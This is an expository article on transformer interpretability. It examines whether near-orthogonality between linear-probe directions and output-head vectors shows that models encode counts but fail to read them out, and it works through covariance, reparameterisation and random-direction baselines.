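# Probe directions and output-head vectors in transformers: what their cosine similarity shows about readout

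## Probes, output heads and the counting claim

A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether it contains certain information. The method suits transformers, the networks behind large language models, because a transformer's state at any layer is a list of numbers for each word of the text. Probes often succeed where the model fails. For example, a model that has just processed a passage about four cats may answer "3" when asked how many there were, while a probe on its internal state gives 4. Several papers from 2026 explain such cases by geometry. They compare the direction the probe relies on with the vectors the model uses to score its possible answers, find the two almost perpendicular, and conclude that the model holds the answer but fails to output it. How far the angle supports that conclusion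 depends on how a transformer turns its internal state into a word.

### From a prompt to a logit

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector of d numbers. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, d is 4,096. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The hidden state h is the vector at one token position after a given layer.

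Each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, and feed-forward layers transform it at a single position. In models with large d, Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors for input and output tokens lie mostly within a small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves the rest for information that layers pass to one another and that doesn't directly concern the output.

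The model predicts the next token directly from only one vector, the last layer's hidden state at the last position of the prompt. It first normalises this vector, rescaling it to a standard size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. It then applies the output head, a matrix that contains one vector of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary (151,936 tokens in Qwen3-8B). The dot product of a token's output vector, u, with the normalised state is the token's logit, or raw score. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

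In a toy model with three dimensions, let the normalised final state be (2, 1, 4), the output vector for "3" be (1, 0.5, 0) and the one for "4" be (0.5, 1, 0). The logits are 2.5 and 2.0, and if the vocabulary had no other tokens, softmax would give "3" a probability of 0.62. The gap of 0.5 between the logits is also the dot product of the state with the answer contrast, which is the difference between the two output vectors, (0.5, −0.5, 0). Only the state's component along this contrast determines which of the two answers scores higher. The third coordinate of the state has no effect on either logit.

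Papers differ on whether an output vector is a row or a column. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) writes the output head as a vocabulary-by-d matrix, so each token has a row. Code usually stores it this way too, under the name lm_head. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the transpose, so each token has a column. Some papers switch between the two. The numbers are the same either way, and "output vector" covers both.

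### Linear probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts with known answers, stores the hidden states from one layer and position, and fits a linear function from states to answers. The model stays exactly as it was. For a numerical answer the usual choice is ridge regression. The probe predicts w·h + b, and fitting chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α‖w‖²

where y is the true answer and the second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less prone to fitting noise. The weight vector w is the probe direction. In the toy model, w = (0, 0, 1) with b = 0 gives a prediction of 4.

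When the answer is one of two categories, logistic regression uses the same kind of linear score but converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, so a score of 2 becomes 0.88. With more than two categories, the probe has one weight vector per category followed by a softmax, which is the same form as an output head.

R² is the common measure of a numerical probe's accuracy. It equals one minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the true values from their mean. If the true counts are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, the squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared deviations to 2, so R² is 0.99. Always guessing the mean would score 0. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of about a quarter of a unit, so rounding the prediction usually gives the right count.

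The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 24/25 = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular, or orthogonal. The toy probe direction (0, 0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0 with both output vectors, so neither logit reflects the count, even though a probe recovers it perfectly from the state. This is a small example of the failure that the counting papers describe.

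Probes and the logit lens both predate the counting claim. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, which measure something without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. No layer can add information about the image, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear function to extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn the task from its own training labels, so they designed a control task that gives each word an arbitrary fixed label, which a probe can only memorise. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control; a probe with a hidden layer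 scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about the representation. The logit lens, from 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output head to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, and shows which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there.

### Decodable, read out, used

Information is *decodable* if a trained probe can recover it from the hidden state. It is *read out* if the answer tokens' logits depend on it in the hidden state that the output head receives. It is *used* if removing or altering it changes the model's output, by whatever path. Each can hold without some of the others. For example, a model that chooses between "cat" and "cats" may use a count even if no digit's logit depends on it.

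Reading out the right information does not guarantee a correct answer either. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of factual errors, identifies the relevant quantity as the projection of the final normalised state onto the correct token's output vector. Even when that projection is positive and sizeable, so that the information reaches the logits, another token can still score higher.

The clearest evidence that what probes can decode differs from what a model uses comes from vision. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images until it made no mistakes. They then copied hidden states from a run on one image into a run on another, a technique called activation patching, and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, copying the state at an object's position changed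 the prediction from 1 to 2, though probes recovered the total count only poorly from such states. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the states did not change the prediction. By then the model had already gathered the information it needed at a separate summary position, so it no longer used the counts at the object positions.

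Researchers who build probes already know this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) names the disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions should then confirm. The counting papers try to connect the probe to the model by also measuring the angle between probe directions and output-head vectors.

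### Garcia's counting study

Garcia made the fullest version of the argument in a paper published in May 2026. The main task is to count the items of one kind in a short synthetic prompt, where the answer is a single digit from 1 to 9. The models come from three open families, Pythia, Mistral and Qwen3, and range from 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. These are small models, well short of the strongest systems of 2026. The results concern their internal workings and don't measure what AI in general can count.

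Garcia fitted ridge probes at every layer to predict the count. In Qwen3-8B, a probe fitted on 800 prompts already reached an R² of 0.993 on new prompts at layer 2 of 36, and the best probes in all the main models exceeded 0.99. Rounding the probe's prediction gave the right count on 98.7% of the 600 prompts in the main comparison. The model's own answers were right on 13.7%, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing among nine digits.

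The 13.7% is a digit-restricted accuracy, meaning that Garcia compared only the logits of the nine digit tokens and took the highest. Across the full vocabulary the model scored zero, because a non-digit token, such as a space or line break, ranked highest on every prompt. Qwen3-8B got 88.7% right on more natural counting prompts in its chat format, where it could write up to 15 tokens. The failure under study is therefore in ranking the right digit highest in one step after an unusual prompt, rather than a general inability to count.

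Garcia then computed the absolute cosine between each layer's probe direction and the output vectors of the number tokens, and reported values of at most 0.032 at every layer, which means angles of at least about 88 degrees. Many of these probes take as input the average of the hidden states at the counted items' positions, a vector that the output head never receives. At the last position of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer, the cosines were even smaller, at most 0.014. Garcia concluded that the models encode the count but that their output heads are misaligned with it, a "geometric readout bottleneck", and supported this with significance tests, comparison tasks that had larger cosines, and an experiment that retrained the digits' output vectors.

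In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues studied six models on single-digit counting and reached nearly the same diagnosis as Garcia. They concluded that the digits' output vectors are orthogonal to the subspace that carries the count, which makes a correctly computed count unreadable at the output.

### The inference in four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

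1. A linear probe recovers the correct answer from the hidden state, even when the model answers wrongly.
2. The probe direction is nearly orthogonal to the output vectors of the answer tokens.
3. Therefore the output head does not read the answer out.
4. Therefore this misalignment causes the wrong answer.

Step 1 is a claim about decodability. The evidence for it is probe accuracy on new prompts, checked against shuffled labels or a control task and measured separately on the prompts the model gets wrong. The separate measurement is needed because a probe that is right 95% of the time will be right on most of the model's errors even if its successes have nothing to do with them, so many cases where the probe is right and the model is wrong are to be expected. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) noticed this in their own data in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* and looked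 at the wrong answers alone. They asked seven open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters for the length of a list. When the models answered wrongly, probes recovered the true length in 85 to 96% of cases, against about 7% with shuffled labels. A probe trained to predict the number the model actually wrote did worse on the same states, at 40 to 76%. Step 1 therefore seems well supported for counting.

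A model may not have a single count direction to measure. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports probes on four models that take both images and text. A probe with one direction for the whole number scale was unreliable, especially in the later layers, while probes with a separate weight vector for each count kept working. For a model like that, step 2 would have to compare a set of directions with the output vectors, and the cosine of one ridge probe would describe very little.

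Step 2 is easy to measure, since both vectors are available and the cosine takes one line of code. Interpreting the result is harder. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.032 means little without knowing what chance would produce. The probe's layer also matters, as does whether the probe is compared with individual output vectors or with answer contrasts, since only the contrasts determine which digit scores higher.

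Step 3 moves the argument from weights to behaviour. The direct test of whether the digit logits depend on the count is to measure how they change with the true count, either at the final state or at earlier layers with the logit lens. The probe direction is only a proxy for this. It is the set of weights that a regression fitted to recover the count, and the count may also shift the hidden state along other directions that do affect the digit logits.

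*RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark on which video models count repeated actions, argues for something close to step 3 without using an angle. Its probe is a linear classifier on the state after the last layer, trained on 1,000 labelled clips. The output head is also a linear map on that state, after normalisation, so *RepProbe* reasons that whatever the probe can recover is available to the output head too, and that the fault must lie in the output pathway. This is a good argument that *some* output head could have produced the right count, but the actual one might not use the count at all, or might pick it up too weakly to overcome a bias towards another answer. The benchmark's results suggest a strong bias. When the choice was among the number words from "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen". Ait Hou and colleagues are more cautious about the same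 kind of gap. They describe the count as surviving even though the answer goes wrong late, and say explicitly that this does not prove that the output head uses the probe's coordinates.

Step 4 is a causal claim, which measurements of a fixed model cannot settle. Testing it requires removing or adding the direction in the hidden state, or retraining the output vectors, and then checking which answers change. There are also other possible explanations for the same errors. *Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra) studied two models of about 30 billion parameters and found, as other studies have, that the count remains linearly recoverable when the answer is wrong. But the errors appeared at high counts, where the hidden states crowd together. The average states for neighbouring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer to each other than those for neighbouring low counts. If crowding causes the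 errors, an output head could confuse 8 with 9 even if it pointed in a good direction.

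## What the angle between a probe and an output vector implies for the logits

If the cosine between a probe direction w and a token's output vector u is zero, adding any multiple of w to the final normalised state leaves that token's logit unchanged. The output head multiplies this state, x, by u to give the logit u·x. Adding tw to x gives a logit of u·(x + tw) = u·x + t(u·w), and the last term is zero because u and w are perpendicular. By the same calculation, adding any multiple of u to x leaves the probe's prediction unchanged.

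This holds only at the normalised state. Before normalisation, adding a vector along w also lengthens the state, and normalisation then shrinks the state's other components. If the added vector is perpendicular to the state and equally long, the logit of a token whose output vector is perpendicular to w is divided by √2.

*Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on steering models that take both images and text, applies the exact result correctly. Its training method moves the state along the answer contrast, towards the right answer, while keeping the probe's score from getting worse. In Qwen3.5-9B the angles between probe directions and answer contrasts ranged from 86.18 to 88.74 degrees, so the two aims hardly conflict. However, the same angles don't support the paper's second conclusion, that the output head leaves the probe's information "largely unused", which is step 3 of the counting argument.

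When the output vector u is perpendicular to the probe direction w, the part of the state along w contributes nothing to the logit. But the rest of the state determines the logit, and it may also vary with the count. For example, adding a fourth cat to the passage may move the state in a direction other than w, which can change the logit.

### Correlation across real prompts

Whether a logit follows the count depends on how the logit and the probe's prediction vary together from prompt to prompt. Let Σ be the activation covariance of x, a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinates i and j. The weighted sum w·x then has variance wᵀΣw, and its covariance with u·x is wᵀΣu. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

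corr(w·x, u·x) = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

Deleting Σ from this expression leaves the cosine. The expression equals the cosine for every pair of vectors only when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

When a state's coordinates have unequal variances, the cosine between a probe w and an output vector u can be very different from the correlation between the probe's output and the logit. Suppose the state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, so its covariance matrix is Σ = diag(100, 1). Let w = (1, 3) and u = (3, −1). Their dot product is 3 − 3 = 0, so their cosine is 0. The covariance between the probe's output and the logit is wᵀΣu = 300 − 3 = 297, and their variances are wᵀΣw = 109 and uᵀΣu = 901, so their correlation is 297/√(109 × 901) ≈ 0.95. The correlation is high because both vectors put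 a positive weight on the first coordinate, which accounts for most of the variance in both outputs.

The cosine can also be close to 1 when the logit falls as the probe's prediction rises. With Σ = diag(10000, 1), w = (0.1, 1) and u = (−0.1, 1), the cosine is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98. However, the small first weights have opposite signs, and the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, so the covariance is −100 + 1 = −99. Both variances are 101, which gives a correlation of −0.98.

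The same thing can happen in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose one coordinate carries half of the total variance and the others share the rest equally. Suppose also that two perpendicular unit vectors each have a weight of 1/64 on the high-variance coordinate, which is the typical size of a coordinate in a unit vector of this dimension. Their scores have a correlation of 0.5, or −0.5 if one of the two weights is negative.

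Real hidden states are far from isotropic. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, note that a few dimensions carry a disproportionate share of the variance in transformer activations. Probes often depend on the other dimensions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters play 30 personas and tried to recover the persona from the hidden state. Linear probes reached AUCs of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80 on the three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching each state to its nearest neighbours by cosine reached only 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. Keeping just the ten directions of greatest variance made the matching slightly worse, while keeping ten directions taken from the probe's weights raised it to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.71. The gap between probes and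 cosine matching largely disappeared when they tested the sentiment of single sentences. Where the gap exists, a probe gives most of its weight to low-variance directions, but the little weight it gives to high-variance ones can still determine how its score correlates with a logit.

A zero cosine between w and u does imply a zero correlation if w is an eigenvector of Σ. In that case Σw is a multiple of w, so wᵀΣu is the same multiple of w·u and is zero when w·u is zero. The condition means that variation along w is uncorrelated with variation in every perpendicular direction. A researcher can check it from the stored hidden states by computing the cosine between w and Σw.

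### Probe weights and the encoding direction

For a probe fitted by least squares, Σw has a simple meaning. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

Σw = Cov(x, y)

where y is the true count and Cov(x, y) is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the count. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀΣw = Cov(u·x, y), the covariance of the logit with the true count. So uᵀΣw measures whether the logit follows the count, and uᵀw doesn't.

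The encoding direction a is Cov(x, y) divided by the variance of y. It is the average change in the state when the count goes up by one, as estimated by a linear fit. Its dot product with an output vector u is the average change in that token's logit per extra item. If u·a is zero, the logit has no linear relation to the count, whatever Σ is.

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction when they trained classifiers on brain scans. In 2014 Haufe and colleagues called the classifier's weights a filter and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern, and warned against interpreting one as the other. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses their conversion from weights to pattern, a = Σw, because correlations among features influence the weights.

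*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example that applies directly here. The first coordinate of a state is the count minus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. The best probe is w = (1, 1), because adding the coordinates cancels the noise and recovers the count exactly. The encoding direction, however, is (1, 0), because the second coordinate is unrelated to the count and the probe uses it only to cancel the noise in the first.

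In this example, an output vector equal to (1, −1) is perpendicular to w, but its logit is the count minus twice the noise, so it rises by one with each extra item. An output vector equal to (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with w, but its logit is pure noise. Judging by cosine with the probe direction would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the second logit depends on the count and the first does not.

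The counting papers usually fit probes with ridge regression. With penalty α and n prompts, the probe direction w satisfies Σw + (α/n)w = Cov(x, y). When α is small, w is close to the least-squares filter. As α grows, w turns towards Cov(x, y), the encoding direction. Two researchers who use different penalties can therefore report different cosines for the same states and output head. When the output vector u is exactly perpendicular to w, multiplying the equation by uᵀ removes the penalty term, so uᵀΣw again equals the logit's covariance with the count, which may be any size.

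In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) also tried other ways of finding the direction, using layers 31 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. The absolute cosine with the output vectors was 0.011 for ridge weights and 0.038 for the difference between mean hidden states, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Garcia treated both as near random and concluded that orthogonality doesn't depend on the probing method. But the difference of means estimates the encoding direction, which is what matters for the logits, and its cosine is more than three times the ridge value. This larger cosine doesn't prove that the digit logits follow the count, partly because a higher count might raise all nine digit logits equally.

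A logit might correlate with the number of cats in a passage only because longer passages contain more cats. Prompts that vary length and count separately avoid this problem. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, describe a similar problem for probes. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to rely on the language.

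### Changing the cosine without changing the model

A further difficulty is that some changes to the weights alter these cosines while leaving every output of the model exactly as it was.

Adding the same vector v to every output vector in the vocabulary changes their cosines with the probe but leaves the model's probabilities the same. Every logit changes by v·x, and a shift that all logits share does not change the softmax output. If v is a large enough positive multiple of the probe direction w, every output vector points almost exactly along w. The probe's cosine with the output vectors for all nine digits could therefore rise from 0 to 0.99 while the model still gives the same wrong answers.

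The learned weights in the final normalisation, known as the gain, introduce a second ambiguity, because moving them into the output vectors leaves the logits unchanged. Suppose the gain is (2, 1) and the stored output vector is (1, −2). The logit is 2x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates before the gain. A gain of (1, 1) with a stored vector of (2, −2) gives the same logit on every prompt. However, a probe with w = (1, 1) on the state before the gain has a cosine of −0.32 with the first stored vector and 0 with the second. A comparison between hidden-state probes and the stored rows of the output head, such as Garcia's, therefore depends on where the model's designers put the gain.

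In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw a general rule from such cases. If a change of parameters preserves the model's function but alters some quantity, that quantity describes the parameters and not the function. In general, only rotations and uniform rescaling of the space preserve cosines. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between a trained model's weights are facts about that model, but they add that anyone who wants to claim more than a fact about one set of weights must first show that the angles are stable across training runs.

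Moving the gain, or making any other change of coordinates, doesn't affect the correlation formula's result, because Σ changes to match any change in w and u, and the probe's scores and the logits stay the same. Adding v to every output vector changes the logits but not the probabilities. If v is a large multiple of w, every digit's logit then correlates almost perfectly with the probe's score. Adding v also shifts u·a, the change in a logit per extra item.

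Both ambiguities are easy to fix. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, multiplies the gain into the output vectors and subtracts their average over the vocabulary before analysing them. For the choice between two answers, the answer contrast is enough, because any vector that all tokens share cancels in it. With the gain included, the contrast is therefore the right vector to compare with a direction in the state. It is also the right u for the correlation and for u·a, since neither then depends on v.

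This matters a great deal for digits because their output vectors are similar. Garcia found that in Qwen3-8B they have an average length of 1.455 and an average pairwise cosine of 0.735, so roughly three quarters of their squared length is a component that all nine share. The cosine between w and the vector for "4" therefore mainly reflects whether the probe direction favours digits in general. Two digit vectors with these average values differ by a vector of length 1.06. If w has a cosine of 0.03 with both "3" and "8", its cosine with their difference is 0, but if the cosines are −0.03 and 0.03, it is 0.08. Both cases are consistent with a report that states only that every cosine is at most 0.032 in absolute value.

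The choice among digits depends only on what remains after their shared component cancels. Garcia argues from the same similarity that one count direction can't select a digit because it raises all nine logits together, but that shared increase doesn't affect which digit ranks highest. It does affect whether digits rank above tokens such as a space or line break, which ranked highest on every prompt when Qwen3-8B's whole vocabulary was allowed. The contrast to measure in that case is between the right digit and the line break.

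In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compute a contrast by taking the dot product of the final normalised state with the difference between the right and wrong answers' output vectors, and they check its sign. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher logit than "are". When they combined the same state with the output head from the end of training, "are" had the higher logit. This is direct evidence, obtained without a probe direction or an angle, that the state held usable information that the early output head failed to express.

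Even a small component along an answer contrast can change which answer the model prefers if the leading answers' logits are already close. Xu gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" may be almost equally likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't change which word is preferred, but slightly changing their difference can. Xu tested ten models of up to 8 billion parameters by altering the final state along the 5% of directions that the output head amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The difference between the two leading candidates' output vectors lies disproportionately in those directions.

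### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose a different way to make angles meaningful, starting from a broader version of the ambiguity. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every output vector u by Au and every final state x by A⁻ᵀx (the inverse of A's transpose times x) leaves the logits unchanged. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it does not favor the angles in one version over those in another.

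They suggest choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, by what the words mean. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because one word can't make both changes. A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues derive an explicit form,

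⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(U)⁻¹ v

where Cov(U) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. In effect it stretches the directions in which output vectors vary little and shrinks those in which they vary a lot, an operation known as whitening.

The derivation assumes that such an inner product exists and that the model has d mutually separable concepts (4,096 for Qwen3-8B) whose directions span the space. It also assumes that knowing one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary gives no information about a separable concept's value. For instance, "French" shouldn't help predict "male". These assumptions still leave d scale factors free. Park and colleagues set them all to one and say they have no principle for choosing them.

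Later tests weaken the case for the causal cosine. Acharya and colleagues used whitening to carry concept directions from one language to another, in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and a control that applied the same amounts of stretching along random directions did so 51.0% of the time. The directions that Cov(U) supplies therefore made no measurable difference to this task. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, repeated the method of Park and colleagues with nonsense categories and with random, untrained output vectors, and found the same perpendicular arrangement. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The critique attributes these results to whitening, which pushes vocabulary vectors apart, and to high-dimensional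 spaces, where most directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. If so, a near-zero causal cosine between a probe and a digit contrast would be as hard to interpret as a near-zero ordinary cosine.

Cov(U) is also a poor match for the counting question. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the contrast between "3" and "4" counts no more than one between two obscure word fragments, and it doesn't depend on which hidden states the prompts produce. The correlation formula also replaces the ordinary inner product, but it uses the covariance of hidden states on the prompts under study. Its result can change with the choice of prompts, which is acceptable if the question is whether the model reads out the count on those prompts.

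Acharya and colleagues also found that directions for word-level concepts such as verb forms, when estimated from hidden states, tended to lie where output vectors vary little. This held for difference-of-means directions in all 17 models, but the effect was stronger than for random directions in only 13. Linear probes on Llama and Qwen models gave the same pattern. The differences between the matching output vectors, measured in four models, lay where output vectors vary a lot. This bears on step 2 because it suggests that small cosines between the two kinds of direction may be normal rather than peculiar to tasks that models fail.

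### Reading a number off one direction

If an output head read the count properly from a single direction, that direction's cosines with the output vectors for the nine digits wouldn't all be large, and one of them would be zero.

Let c be the estimate of the count along that direction. The right digit k is the one nearest to c, the one with the smallest (c − k)². Turning this into a score gives −λ(c − k)²/2, where λ sets how sharply the model prefers the nearest digit. Expanding the square produces three terms, and the one in c² is the same for all digits, so softmax ignores it. What remains is

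logit of k = λ(kc − k²/2)

With λ = 10 and c = 4.2, the logits of "3", "4" and "5" are 81, 88 and 85, so "4" has the highest logit. The top digit changes at the halfway points, 3.5, 4.5 and so on. Most output heads have no separate constant to supply the k²/2 term, but a direction along which the state has the same value on every prompt can supply it.

In this formula, the logit of digit k rises with c at a rate of λk. After subtracting the average over the nine digits, the rate is λ(k − 5), which is −4λ for "1", −3λ for "2", zero for "5", and 4λ for "9". The model still answers "5" correctly on passages with five cats, even though "5" has no alignment with the probe. Its logit is higher than those of the lower digits once c exceeds 4.5, and higher than those of the higher digits until c reaches 5.5.

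An average of absolute cosines discards this pattern. If digits of equal length have centred cosines of −0.04, −0.03, and so on up to 0.04, the average absolute value is 0.022. Shuffling the nine values among the digits leaves that average unchanged, but the shuffled head can't produce the right counts. It is more informative to check whether the signed values rise linearly with k. An output head may track the count along a different direction from the probe's, so the linear rise should appear in the products u·a with the encoding direction, whatever the cosines with w are. If the average states for different counts lie along a curve, as the multimodal models with a separate probe vector for each count suggest, the pattern is more complicated than a straight line, and the logits themselves are easier to examine.

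A small cosine between the final state and an output vector can produce a large logit. Final normalisation with a gain of one gives a state with 4,096 coordinates a length of √4096 = 64. For an output vector of length 1.455, the largest possible logit is 64 × 1.455 = 93, so a logit of 10 needs a cosine of 0.107, an angle of almost 84 degrees. If the contrast between two digits' output vectors has length 1.06, a cosine of 0.03 between that contrast and the state creates a gap of 2 between the logits, enough to make one digit about seven times as likely as the other.

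Those are cosines with the whole state. For an encoding direction, the effect also depends on how far the state moves when the count rises by one, so the cosine alone doesn't show whether the readout is strong or weak. If the state moves by 20 units, a cosine of 0.09 with the contrast shifts the gap by 2. If it moves by 5, the same shift requires a cosine of 0.38.

### Probes at earlier layers

The discussion so far covers the state that the output head receives, but a probe at an earlier layer reads a state that later layers will still change. A small push along w at layer 2 changes a logit by approximately uᵀJw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the final normalised state with respect to the state at layer 2. Because layers add to the state, J is the sum of an identity matrix and a term for the later layers' response to the push, up to the scaling of the final normalisation. The identity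 matrix represents the direct path, along which the push reaches the output head unchanged, and uᵀw covers only this path. If a later layer responds to the component along w by adding a proportional amount of u to the state, the logit responds strongly even though u and w are perpendicular.

Yao and colleagues argue that comparing directions from different layers requires an explicit map from one layer's states to the other's, because having the same number of coordinates doesn't by itself make two vectors comparable.

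There is good evidence that models change coordinates in this way. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input vector with its output vector in models that learn the two separately, and found them largely orthogonal. Models often repeat words from their prompts, which the logic of step 3 would rule out for a model like this. The later layers carry the information from the input directions to the output directions.

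*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined the directions in which each layer writes to the state. For each direction, it took the highest cosine with any output vector, after subtracting the average output vector, and compared it with 0.143, the value for random directions. In the first two thirds of the layers, the typical direction was within 0.01 of chance. No model exceeded chance before the last third, where the excess was at most about 0.03. The state entering the final normalisation scored 0.249. A model can therefore have chance-level cosines in its middle layers and still show clear alignment at the end.

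Early exit saves computation by producing some tokens before the last layer. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, calls intermediate states "largely unreadable" by the output head without a trained matrix that converts them to the coordinates it expects. With such a matrix halfway through a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 96% of the tokens in arithmetic word problems could exit early while mostly staying among the full model's likely choices, compared with 8% for explanations in Chinese. The conversion is imperfect even for arithmetic, since three models that each solved sixty problems when run in full solved only 10 to 28 of them with early exit. Still, much of the information about the next token was present halfway through, in directions that the output head can't use without conversion.

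The meaning of a probe's cosine therefore depends on the probe's layer. Garcia's most accurate probes were at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-410M, but at layer 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 39 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. All four had cosines of at most 0.032 with the digits' output vectors. In Qwen3-8B and Pythia-410M, nearly the whole network still had to run after the probe's layer, so the cosine describes a direct path that the model may hardly use for counting. In Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B, the direct path is most of what remains, so the main thing the cosine leaves out is the covariance of the states.

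## How large a cosine chance alone produces

The cosines that chance alone would produce depend on the number of dimensions and on what counts as a random direction.

### Random directions in many dimensions

The simplest baseline is the isotropic one, which compares a fixed vector u with a direction v that is equally likely to point anywhere. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the mean and variance of their cosine from symmetry. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can assume u points along the first axis. If v has length 1, the cosine is then its first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of 0. Its variance is therefore 1/d, and its standard deviation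 is 1/√d.

The probability density of a cosine z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), a formula that *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses to set its threshold for chance. When d is large, this is almost exactly a normal curve. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

mean of |cos| ≈ √(2/(πd)) ≈ 0.80/√d

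| d | Example | Standard deviation | Mean absolute value | Angles of 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Pythia-410M | 0.0313 | 0.0249 | 86.5° to 93.5° |
| 4,096 | Qwen3-8B | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 88.2° to 91.8° |
| 5,120 | Qwen3-14B | 0.0140 | 0.0112 | 88.4° to 91.6° |

In three dimensions, all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely between two random directions, and only 9% of pairs are within 5 degrees of perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, all but about one pair in 40 million fall within that range. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves a precise version of what it calls the folklore that random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal. The typical deviation from 90 degrees shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

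"Nearly 90 degrees" therefore describes almost any pair of directions in a language model, and a random direction is more likely to fall below a fixed cosine threshold in a model with more dimensions. Its absolute cosine with a given output vector is below 0.032 69% of the time in Pythia-410M, 96% in Qwen3-8B and 98% in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-14B, where d = 5,120, the average absolute cosine for a random direction is 0.011. Garcia reports the same value and describes the misalignment as sharper in that model, but the extra dimensions alone could explain the lower number.

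Weak alignment can also be mistaken for no alignment. *Say What You Know* calls its probe directions and answer contrasts nearly orthogonal, but its random baseline is narrow, at 90.01 ± 0.90 degrees. The cosines on its eight tasks run from 0.022 to 0.067, which is 1.4 to 4.3 standard deviations above zero, and six exceed two standard deviations. All eight are positive, so each probe direction points slightly towards the answer it predicts. The tasks aren't independent, since several share the same two answer letters, but the pattern looks more like weak alignment than none.

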